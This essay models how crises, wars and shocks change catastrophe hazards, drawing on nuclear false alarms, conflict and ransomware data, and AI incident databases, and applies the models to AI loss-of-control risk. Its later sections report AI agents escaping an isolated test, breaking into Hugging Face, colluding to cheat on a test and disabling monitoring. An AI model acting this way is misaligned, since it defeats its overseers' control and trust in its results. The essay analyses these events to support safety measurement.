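Nobody has counted how often a war leads to loss of control of AI, but researchers in other fields have estimated hazards that change with the state of the world. They used records of false nuclear alarms, territorial disputes, failed democracies and ransomware attacks. Some estimates rest on hundreds of events, and others on a single crisis and a good deal of judgement.

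### False alarms in calm and in crisis

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) uses a fault tree to estimate the yearly chance that US or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for a nuclear attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. The fault tree leaves out deliberate first strikes and weapons launched without orders.

In the US system, an alarm can pass through three stages. When one type of sensor, satellite or radar, indicates a missile launch, officers hold a conference to check it. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the launch, they hold another conference to assess the threat. If they are then highly confident that an attack is under way, they brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch US missiles before the incoming ones could prevent a launch. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian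 procedures are roughly the same.

The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they arrive independently at a constant average rate. As in an event tree, the rate of mistaken launches is the rate of alarms multiplied by the chance that an alarm passes each later stage. The rates for different kinds of alarm can be added together.

Barrett and colleagues estimate the danger separately for calm and crisis because leaders and warning systems may behave differently in a crisis. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) draws on the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's account of NORAD, the command that runs the US warning system. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the likelihood of an attack, and any two of these were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis, intelligence already points towards an attack, so a false alarm from a single faulty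 sensor could be enough for high confidence. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a crisis it would have treated an unexplained failure as a sign of attack.

In the model, a first-stage alarm becomes dangerous during a crisis if officers cannot explain it before the time for a decision runs out. If they need y minutes on average to explain an alarm and have w minutes, the chance that they fail is e^(−w/y). For an apparent attack on Russia by land-based missiles, the model's central values are 3.5 minutes needed and 16 minutes available, which give a chance of about 1 percent. For missiles from a submarine near the coast, the time available is close to zero, so officers would fail to explain almost every alarm in time.

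The table shows the main inputs. The alarm counts are American, and the model uses them for both countries.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US counts, 1977 to 1983 |
| Second-stage alarms | none in four years, two in each of the other three | US counts, 1977 to 1983 |
| Start of a crisis | most likely 0.02 a year, at most 0.06 | one to three crises in 50 years |
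| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch in calm | one third on average | one case without a launch |
| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | one half on average | no cases |

The only case during a period of calm is from 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm that reached Russia's leaders. To estimate the probability of a launch, p, from so little evidence, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n cases without a launch, the probability density for p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and its average is 1/(n + 2). The average is 1/3 for calm, with one case, and 1/2 for a crisis, with none. The crisis figure is higher only because the data include no crisis cases.

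With the same method, if no alarm has gone past the second stage, halving the number of alarms almost doubles the estimated chance that the next one will, so the estimated total risk barely changes. The estimated chance is 1/32 after 30 such alarms and 1/17 after 15. Barrett and colleagues found this effect in their own results, and it will also appear when this method is used to estimate AI risk from a short list of near misses.

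The estimates come from 10,000 runs of the model, with each input drawn from its range. In the main version, leaders might act on a false alarm at any time, and the probability of a mistaken launch averages 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent and 90 percent of results between 0.02 and 7 percent. In a second version, leaders believe alarms only during a crisis. The average is then 1 percent a year and the median 0.3 percent, with 90 percent of results between 0.001 and 5 percent.

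Crises thus account for about half of the average risk in the main version. With the average inputs, they begin at a rate of 0.027 a year and last 21.5 days, so the two countries spend only 0.16 percent of the time in crisis, or about 14 hours a year. For half the risk to fall in those hours, the hazard rate during a crisis has to be roughly 600 times the rate in calm periods. Because the published averages are rounded to one digit, they support only an estimate of "several hundred times".

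Most of that multiplier comes from the rules for handling alarms, which let far more alarms reach the stage where leaders decide whether to launch. Leaders' greater readiness to launch contributes only a factor of 1.5. The effect of the alarm rules is better supported than the rest of the estimate because it is based on documented procedures and counts of alarms.

It also suggests that both countries keep their submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give officers more time to explain each alarm. In the version where only crises are dangerous, this would lower the median risk from 0.3 to 0.03 percent a year.

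Events in Barrett and colleagues' model cannot cause a crisis, which limits what it can show about interacting risks. They include nuclear terrorism, since a terrorist's bomb might look like an attack by the other country, but they assume that its timing is unrelated to crises. In the main version, such attacks cause serious false alarms at a median rate of 0.0006 a year. In the second version, an attack is dangerous only if it happens to fall within a crisis, and the rate drops to 0.0000008. But a nuclear explosion in Moscow or Washington could easily start a crisis. Barrett and colleagues mention this possibility, and if the model included it, much of that 750-fold drop could disappear.

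The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence about whether the estimates are right. The 37 years without a mistaken launch from 1975 to 2012 are grounds for rejecting an average probability above about 8 percent a year, but at 2 percent a year there would be a 47 percent chance of going that long without one. The alarm counts are also old, because NORAD has not released figures since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall patterns than to any single result.

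### The worst month of the Cuban missile crisis

The cryptographer Martin Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he judges that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis, in 1962, probably carried more than 10 percent of all the risk of nuclear war in the first 66 years of that era, although it made up only 0.13 percent of the time.

A hazard ratio follows directly. The month had at least 10 percent of the risk in 0.13 percent of the time, and the rest of the era had at most 90 percent in 99.87 percent of the time:

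(0.10/0.0013) / (0.90/0.9987) ≈ 85

The hazard rate in that month was therefore at least about 85 times the average for the rest of the era. The ratio would be higher if compared only with calm periods, because the rest of the era includes other dangerous moments, such as the Berlin crisis of 1961. But Hellman chose the worst month with hindsight, so a typical crisis would have a lower ratio.

The figure of 85 is only as reliable as the judgement behind it, because nobody can observe how much risk a month carried if no war broke out. People who took part in the crisis disagreed widely about the risk. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, while Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even.

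Hellman estimates the current risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 percent a year. If that was also the average since 1955, the cumulative hazard over 66 years was 0.66. Assigning a tenth of that to the worst month gives a 6.4 percent chance of nuclear war in that month. With the same risk in the rest of the era, Bundy's estimate would make the hazard in that month only about 13 times as high as usual. Kennedy's would make it 540 to 920 times as high, if by "war" he meant nuclear war.

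Some evidence that emerged later supports the higher figures. In 1992 Americans learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, which US officials who wanted to invade had not known. In 2002 they learned that Soviet submarines had carried nuclear torpedoes while American destroyers were forcing them to surface. According to one crew member, a captain ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, but another officer talked him out of firing it. Hellman considers 25 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have fired the torpedo.

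The length of the Cuban missile crisis is uncertain. The public thought it had ended on 28 October, after 13 days, but US forces stayed on high alert until well into November, and Hellman notes that American plans to invade Cuba peaked on 15 November. A multi-state model requires a date for the return to calm, which may come well after a public settlement.

Hellman puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 percent a year because figures ten times higher or lower seem implausible. If the risk were 10 percent a year, 66 years without a nuclear war would have been extraordinarily lucky. A risk of 0.1 percent seems too low because the world could then probably get through hundreds of years of nuclear deterrence. If major crises continue to come once every 66 years, there would be about 15 in a thousand years, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

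The second step depends on how dangerous each crisis is. Fifteen crises bring a 14 percent chance of war if Bundy's estimate of one in 100 per crisis is right, but a 63 percent chance if the risk per crisis is 6.4 percent. The argument for 1 percent a year therefore already relies on a judgement about the danger of each crisis, so the two judgements do not independently support each other.

### Forecasting with a constant rate

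Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, calls past risk "highly time-varying" but uses a constant rate to forecast future risk. He argues that nobody can tell when similar crises will occur, so a constant-rate model is reasonable and "perhaps the only one possible".

However, not knowing the date of the next crisis does not rule out other models, such as the three-state model, which also leaves the dates of shocks to chance. To test whether the choice between this model and a constant rate matters, we can give the three-state model values close to Hellman's. Suppose that, on average, crises begin once every 66 years and last a month, and that they make the hazard 85 times as high as in calm. To match a long-run average of 1 percent a year, the hazard has to be 0.0090 a year in calm and 0.77 a year in a crisis. The table compares the chance of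 nuclear war in this model with the chance under a constant rate.

| Period | Constant rate | Random crises, starting in calm | Random crises, starting in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.08% | 0.08% | 4.0% |
| 1 year | 1.0% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 50 years | 39.3% | 39.2% | 42.8% |

Hellman is right that the simpler model is good enough for a world that is calm today, because the two forecasts differ by only 0.2 percentage points even after 50 years. Random crises hardly change the answer to Hellman's main question, which is whether countries can rely on nuclear deterrence indefinitely.

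Once a crisis has begun, the constant rate gives a very poor forecast. It puts the risk for the next month at 0.08 percent, while the other model puts it at 4 percent. Governments usually know when they are in a serious crisis, so there is no reason to leave that out of the forecast. The difference would affect decisions such as whether to postpone a military exercise or keep bombers on alert.

The forecasts that start from a calm period also differ if crises carry more of the risk. If half of the average hazard falls in crises, as in the main version of the model by Barrett and colleagues, a one-month crisis every 66 years has a 25 percent chance of ending in war. The risk over 50 years is 35.5 percent, compared with 39.3 percent under the constant rate. The long-run average hazard is the same in both cases, but concentrating much of it in a few short periods lowers the 50-year risk.

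Hellman suggests asking experts to estimate the rate of major crises and the chance that one leads to nuclear war. Together, these estimates would make up a simple state-based model. In a 2008 paper, he put the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 1 to 50 percent, almost the same range as the gap between Bundy's and Kennedy's estimates.

One crisis may also lead to another, which neither version in the table allows. Hellman warns that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause an international crisis and raise the risk of a war between the United States and Russia or China. To include this, a modeller would have to let the first war raise the rate at which new crises begin.

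### Stages of political conflict

Political scientists have much more data on smaller conflicts, so they can estimate transition rates from events instead of asking for judgements. *Surviving phases* (2016), by Shawna Metzger and Benjamin Jones, introduced multi-state survival models to the field. An analyst who assumes nothing about the shape of the hazard can estimate it for each period by dividing the number of subjects that move from one stage to another by the number in the first stage that could have moved. If five politicians are in office and one retires, the estimated hazard of retirement for that period is 0.2. The analyst then combines the estimates from all periods with the product integral to get the chance of being in each stage later.

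In one application, Metzger and Jones study the survival of democracy. The three stages are democracy, an "exogenous" breakdown, in which someone outside the elected government overthrows it, and an "endogenous" breakdown, in which elected leaders end democracy themselves. They list 123 transitions between stages. There were 49 exogenous breakdowns and 24 endogenous ones. Democracy returned in 83 percent of the exogenous cases and 68 percent of the endogenous ones, though some countries might have recovered after the records ended.

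These percentages suggest that a modeller should model different kinds of shock separately, but they are not recovery rates, which also depend on how long each breakdown lasted. The smallest group of transitions, from endogenous breakdown back to democracy, contains only 15 cases, which is enough for a rough average but too few to test many possible causes of recovery.

Metzger and Jones also used simulated data to show that assuming a factor affects every transition equally can produce wrong estimates. In their simulation, one factor multiplied the hazard of one transition by about 1.6 and the hazard of another by about 20. A model that allowed only one effect for both estimated a multiplier of about 3.5, which is too high for the first transition and too low for the second. An expert who gives a single multiplier for the effect of war on "AI risk" could make the same mistake, since war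 may affect misuse and loss of control very differently.

*Evaluating Conflict Dynamics*, a later paper by Jones and Metzger (2018), applies the method to territorial disputes, using the one between Finland and the Soviet Union over Karelia as an example. That dispute was militarised for 39 months, then dormant for almost two years, and ended after seven months of formal negotiations. A record of only its total length, about six years, would leave out these stages. Territorial disputes go through around 11 transitions between stages on average, and many different sequences lead to the same outcome.

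Jones and Metzger used a dataset of territorial disputes compiled by Paul Huth and Todd Allee. They found that the effect of democracy on whether countries resolve a dispute depends on the dispute's stage, but that these differences disappear over time. The differences between stages support using separate hazards for each state in the model. Their disappearance is evidence against assuming, as a three-state model with a fixed hazard multiplier does, that a factor's effect stays constant for as long as the state lasts.

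Metzger and Jones also describe ways to relax the Markov property, one of which lets the length of the previous stage affect the current hazard. Data on disputes could show whether long periods of fighting make a return to fighting more likely. This would help in modelling the aftermath of a great-power war, although most wars in such data are far smaller.

Conflict data are not a direct measure of catastrophic risk. The terminal event in the study of disputes is a settlement, which is usually a good outcome. Countries that stay in a militarised stage for a long time may also have had worse relations from the start, so a difference between stages does not prove that entering a stage caused the difference.

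### Contagion in cyberattacks

Records of cyberattacks are larger still. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) cites a count of 7,515 publicly reported ransomware attacks in 2025, carried out by up to 124 groups. In these attacks, criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The number of attacks rose by 77 percent in 2023, 9 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2025, roughly tripling in three years.

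Growth this fast and uneven makes contagion hard to measure. Fitting a Hawkes process with a constant base rate attributes part of the overall growth to attacks triggering more attacks, when it could just as well have come from new criminal groups, better tools or more complete reporting.

Hillairet and colleagues credit Bessy-Roland and colleagues (2021) and Boumezoued and colleagues (2025) with showing that Hawkes processes suit the clustering of cyber incidents. Both studies used several linked processes to represent how data breaches affect one another. This line of work also examines whether known software vulnerabilities help to predict the frequency of attacks. This is useful to test because a flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of companies at once. Their breaches will then cluster even if none of them infects another, and data on vulnerabilities reveal part of this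 shared cause.

The model by Hillairet and colleagues comes from epidemiology. It sorts companies into *susceptible*, *infected* and *removed*, meaning recovered or secured. The hazard rate for a susceptible company depends on how many others are infected. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and each infected one would pass the malware to 0.2 others a day if all the others were susceptible. With 10 infected companies, each susceptible one faces a hazard of about 0.002 a day. With 100 infected, the hazard is about 0.02, although nothing about the susceptible company itself has changed.

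In an epidemic, unlike in a basic Hawkes process, the number of possible targets falls over time. Companies that have secured their systems can no longer catch or spread the malware, so the outbreak slows down even after a period of rapid contagion. A warning event may prompt a similar protective response.

Hillairet and colleagues model clustering as the result of both contagion and a hidden shared cause. A company can catch the malware from outside, or one of its units can catch it from another. The infection rates also fluctuate at random, to represent changing conditions that affect many companies together.

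One study fitted a model to attacks attributed to the LockBit ransomware group between May and July 2024, then applied the results to 2,929 companies in the Paris region. In the median case, an insurer covering these companies would pay for losses equal to two days' revenue over a 100-day incident.

The model can reproduce an outbreak, but this does not prove that the attacks spread from victim to victim. All the attacks in the episode were attributed to one group. If that group attacked many targets and then moved on, the number of attacks would rise and fall in much the same way. To distinguish the two explanations, investigators would need to know how the attackers got into each company, for instance whether they used passwords stolen from an earlier victim.

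### Using these methods for AI

The most useful method for AI is to count how often the early steps towards a disaster occur, before the final step has ever happened. Hellman illustrates it with the Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst, the debris broke open a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the plane went down. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have estimated the probability of the remaining steps from fires on other aircraft.

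To find out whether a war or a race between countries makes such steps more common, researchers would also have to record how long each state lasted. If ten serious failures happened in one year of crisis and 20 in ten years of calm, the rate was five times as high in the crisis. Without the durations, the calm period would look more dangerous. The comparison works only if people look equally hard for failures in both states, which is doubtful if a crisis leads to secrecy or closer monitoring.

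Researchers can also study the rules people follow when they receive a warning. A crisis raises the nuclear danger because leaders may act on weaker evidence, whereas with AI the danger could be that they demand stronger evidence. A government at war might receive a warning that would have been enough in peacetime, but refuse to shut down an AI system its forces depend on unless it had overwhelming proof of misbehaviour. Written procedures and exercises could reveal such a change in the standard of evidence before any disaster happens.

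There is only one world history to study, but there are many countries and companies to compare. Researchers could compare how AI developers in different countries handle safety before, during and after a conflict, much as Jones and Metzger compare disputes. This could show how long a conflict's effects on safety work usually last, though it would not measure the hazard of an existential catastrophe.

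The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI failures. Hellman's ratio of 85 describes how much a nuclear crisis raises the risk of nuclear war within the same month. A war would affect the risk of losing control of AI through different mechanisms and probably over many years. If the AI hazard is 0.001 a year in calm periods, multiplying it by 4 for exactly 20 years gives a 7.7 percent risk over that time, while multiplying it by 85 gives 82 percent. If the hazard were 85 times as high for only a month, it would add about as much risk as seven extra years of calm.

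## What AI incidents show so far

Public records of AI incidents are not yet good enough to show whether one kind of failure makes another more likely, though better records eventually should. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) considered fitting a Hawkes process, in which each event raises the rate of later ones, to incidents involving self-driving cars and deepfakes, but the data were too sparse for a reliable estimate. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead tests the more basic question of whether an incident database can show that a risk has changed at all.

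### Six phases of an incident type

Abraham and colleagues borrow their method from disease surveillance, where officials often have to act on incomplete counts. They sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases:

- *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody has noticed one.
- *Rare occurrence*: incidents are sporadic and infrequent relative to use.
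- *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: incidents increase faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
- *Endemic and unmitigated*: the rate has settled at a high level.
- *Endemic and mitigated*: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
- *Rare and mitigated*: controls work well and incidents are infrequent.

This is almost a multi-state model. The intended output includes a matrix with the chance of moving from each phase to each other phase. In a made-up example, a type of incident that is now rare has a 65 percent chance of staying rare and a 30 percent chance of expanding rapidly. But each type is modelled separately, so the matrix can't represent an effect of, say, deepfake fraud on cyberattacks. To include one, a modeller would have to let one type's chances of changing phase depend on the current phase of another.

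### Testing the database on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which the AI Incident Database can be checked against better records. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days, and to report the miles driven. The database relies on volunteers, who submit mostly news articles. It holds 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57 percent of the months in that period have none.

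Abraham and colleagues applied the same phase rules to both records for the years from 2019. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The correlation between the two series was still not significant when one was shifted by up to six months to allow for late reporting.

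Some of the disagreement arises because the database includes incidents outside California and some that involve driver-assistance systems, so even a perfect version would not match the state's collision reports. The low kappa is therefore slightly weaker evidence against the database, but the database is still not a reliable measure of when risk changes.

Press coverage can make the database badly misleading. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its self-driving cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month in California, and that number fell to almost none. But the database recorded more incidents involving self-driving cars after the suspension, because press coverage surged. An analyst with only the database would have concluded that a shock had raised the hazard.

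Abraham and colleagues compared the six months before and after each of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. None had a statistically significant effect. The risk fell after four of the nine events they expected to raise it, and rose after four of the eight they expected to lower it. Uber stopped testing within nine days after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, so almost all of the six months after the crash also came after Uber's response.

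In any case, the database has too few incidents to show most effects. It has three or four incidents with self-driving cars in a typical six months. An event that doubled the rate would raise the count to about seven, an increase that could easily arise by chance.

### The shift in deepfakes

There is no mandatory record of deepfake incidents. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for deepfake use, using the popularity of eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy, and for public attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". They then used an algorithm to look for dates when the average of the adjusted counts changed.

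Abraham and colleagues found a lasting rise from March 2022. The adjusted risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean over the remaining 43 months, and incidents averaged 6.5 a month, up from 0.2 or 0.3 before. They link the change to better generative tools and contrast it with self-driving cars, where incidents usually returned to normal within 6 to 12 months of a crisis. A few identifiable companies run self-driving cars and can stop them, while nobody can recall software that thousands of anonymous users have already copied. In a multi-state model, the recovery rate therefore depends on whether anyone can switch the dangerous system off.

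The date of the rise is less certain than the rise itself. Other reasonable settings move the main break to September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023. The figure of 43 months also refers to an average over the whole period, and 13 of those months fell into the low-risk group when Abraham and colleagues grouped months individually by risk and trend. In a more detailed split of the same data, the adjusted risk is back near its mean from February 2025. Incidents were then at their highest, at 13.2 a month, but the tools had become so much more popular that the adjusted risk was still close to average. All these checks use the same news-based records, so they can't reveal a bias in those records.

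The deepfake data also show that risk rose significantly after a group of early laws and platform bans around January 2020. Abraham and colleagues think risk was already rising, which is much more plausible than the bans making deepfakes more dangerous.

### Delays, attention and missing denominators

The number of incidents in a database is the product of how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the system, and what share of incidents gets recorded. The count alone is not enough to determine any one of these factors.

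The recorded share depends partly on what editors search for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) for February to April 2026 describes 109 new records in the database, many of them older cases found by searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe. The August roundup covers another 148, including a large group from Kosovo that was added because Atherton chose to work backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

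Reporting delays can also distort comparisons over time. The May roundup noted an uptick in failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and lists 12 records under agent failures and cybersecurity. The August roundup, which covers the quarter in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, lists 11, but several agent incidents from late July reached the editors too late to be included. For self-driving cars, the average delay between an incident and its report is 170 days. With delays that long, a comparison made six months after a shock would miss many of the incidents that followed it.

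The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor, which uses language models to find AI incidents in the news. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 9,218 incidents in it, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of one another, so it may count a story again when it returns to the news weeks later. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

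The number of AI incidents can rise even as the rate per use falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the number of such conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60 to 33 percent. This estimate assumes that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT apply to all other chatbots, which may be wrong. The evidence is better for self-driving cars, whose reported crashes in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while crashes per mile fell by roughly 40 percent.

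Incident labels are also uncertain, which affects any attempt to link one type of incident to another. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Analysts who disagree about which incidents are serious will also disagree about which ones count as shocks.

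### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets. Governments and companies noticed this survivable loss of control, so it is a reasonable candidate for a shock that changed the hazard of later failures.

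OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research examine what had happened. They spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a general way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to get their cheating accepted.

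This is some of the most direct evidence, though on a small scale, that one AI failure can lead to another, because the message board let agents build on one another's misconduct. But a shared cause is hard to rule out, since the agents had similar tasks and similar reasons to cheat, and many might have misbehaved without any contact. Running the same test with and without the board, under secure conditions, would show how much the contact contributed.

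OpenAI and METR responded over the next four months. OpenAI said that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones. In October, METR published a further review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), based on three weeks of tests with Redwood Research. It identified several gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI had in place on 21 July. It also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models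 at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

California opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and impose financial penalties. In the attorney general's case, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

These responses are good evidence that people took precautions, as in the protective case of the three-state model, but they don't show whether the hazard fell, or by how much. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that, more monitoring gives less protection than it seems to.

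There is little evidence that the break-in raised the hazard of further failures. The disabled monitoring shows that the danger persisted, but not that the events of July increased it. One possible harmful effect is on openness. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The lawsuit may push companies to publish more. It may also discourage them from keeping thorough internal logs, which can become evidence against them, and a company that keeps worse records will learn less from its near misses.

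There is better evidence for a shared cause. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. OpenAI's spokesperson, defending the company, told Boone that every major AI laboratory has identified the problem. Research that OpenAI published this autumn found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If so, incidents would have become more frequent across the industry in 2026 even if none affected the others.

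Better monitoring also makes the later counts harder to interpret. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times a month and the company detects 30 percent of cases, so it records 30. If it then halves the true number to 50 and improves detection to 80 percent, it records 40. Greater disclosure can have the same effect. If a company went from publishing a third of its incidents to publishing all of them, the public count would triple with no change in the hazard.

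### The autumn rise in cyberattacks

The second possible change of state is a rise in AI-assisted attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, and that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind.

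Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure covers all unauthorised access.

Entering 8 in a model as a hazard multiplier would be a mistake. A single break-in at a software supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to file reports, and the dates of the reports may differ from the dates of the attacks. Sixteen days is also a short period, and it attracted attention because it was so bad. The number of attempted attacks is unknown, so the increase could come from more attempts, a higher success rate or both. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem with earlier attacks on large financial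 companies. In one dataset, breaches rose by about 40 percent in a year across the financial sector but fell from 117 to 50 at its large companies, probably because different organisations had contributed data. They concluded that the trend could not be classified, since attackers do not declare their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported.

The rise came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and a model in which events trigger one another might link the two. Publicity about the break-in could have given criminals ideas. The British account instead points to cheap models and resold access, which would have become available with or without the events at OpenAI. In that case, more capable models could have caused both the agents' misconduct and the criminals' success. It was also hard to separate contagion from shared conditions when modeling earlier ransomware outbreaks.

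A wave of cyberattacks could still raise the hazard of other routes. During an international crisis, a government might mistake a criminal attack for a hostile state's. Attackers might also steal a dangerous AI model and use it without its safeguards. In the earlier event-tree example, eight times as many thefts would raise the rate of serious attacks from 0.002 to 0.016 a year.

But the multiplier may be much smaller for a well-defended laboratory. The National Cyber Security Centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so those attacks may mostly have affected poorly defended organisations. An increase in ordinary breaches is therefore weak evidence that thefts of AI models have increased, and even weaker evidence about war.

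The same statement is a reason to think that the hazard could fall again. Organisations that suffer an attack, or see a competitor suffer one, may install updates and strengthen their passwords, and defenders can use AI too. How long the rise lasts may depend on which models the attackers use. Companies can cut off resold access to their own models, but nobody can withdraw an open model that criminals have already downloaded. In that respect, the attacks resemble deepfakes more than self-driving cars.

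### What would separate the explanations

Even a perfect count of recorded incidents before and after an event cannot show the event's effect, because use and reporting may also have changed. Suppose recorded incidents double, while use grows by half and the share of incidents that people report rises from 30 to 40 percent. Those changes explain the whole increase (1.5 × 4/3 = 2), so the hazard per use has not changed.

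Knowing the true hazard would not be enough either, because it might have changed without the event. Suppose more capable models raise the hazard per task by 5 percent a month. Even if the event had no effect, the average hazard over the six months after it would be 34 percent higher than over the six months before. If the event led to precautions that cut the hazard by a quarter, the two averages would be almost equal, and the precautions would seem to have had no effect.

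A list of incidents by type, with the dates each happened and was reported, would help show whether one type of failure raises the likelihood of another. If AI misuse rises only after losses of control, and not before them, that is consistent with losses of control leading to misuse. A shared cause is more likely to raise both at about the same time, although it may act on one sooner than the other.

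Data on near misses would show whether AI systems are attempting more harmful actions or safeguards are stopping a smaller share of them. Suppose that agents make 40 escape attempts per million hours of work and succeed in 10. After a change in safeguards, they make 60 attempts per million hours and succeed in 6. Successful escapes have fallen by 40 percent because the share of attempts that succeed has dropped from 25 to 10 percent, but attempts have risen by 50 percent. A company that counted only successes could conclude that the danger had fallen and miss the rise in attempts until a safeguard failed.

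Calculating such rates requires knowing the amount of use, such as the number of hours agents work or tasks they attempt. AI companies have these figures for their own systems and could publish them by month and by level of access. For attacks by criminals, the number of attempts against a fixed group of monitored organisations might be a rough substitute.

Companies rarely make safety changes at the same time, so researchers can use the dates of those changes to test whether they worked. If one company isolates its test environments in August and another with similar models waits until November, researchers can compare the two in September and October. If incidents fell only at the first company, that would be evidence that the isolation worked, while a rise at both would point to a shared cause. However, the second company may have become more careful as soon as it heard about the first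 one's incident, in which case the two would look alike even though the incident had made both safer.

Some of this information already exists but isn't public. California's law on frontier AI requires a handful of large developers to report serious security breaches and losses of control, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't require the reports to be published. Under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to several authorities, and nobody is required to combine them. A regulator that received dated reports from every large developer, along with usage figures, could run the comparison above without publishing anything that would help an attacker.
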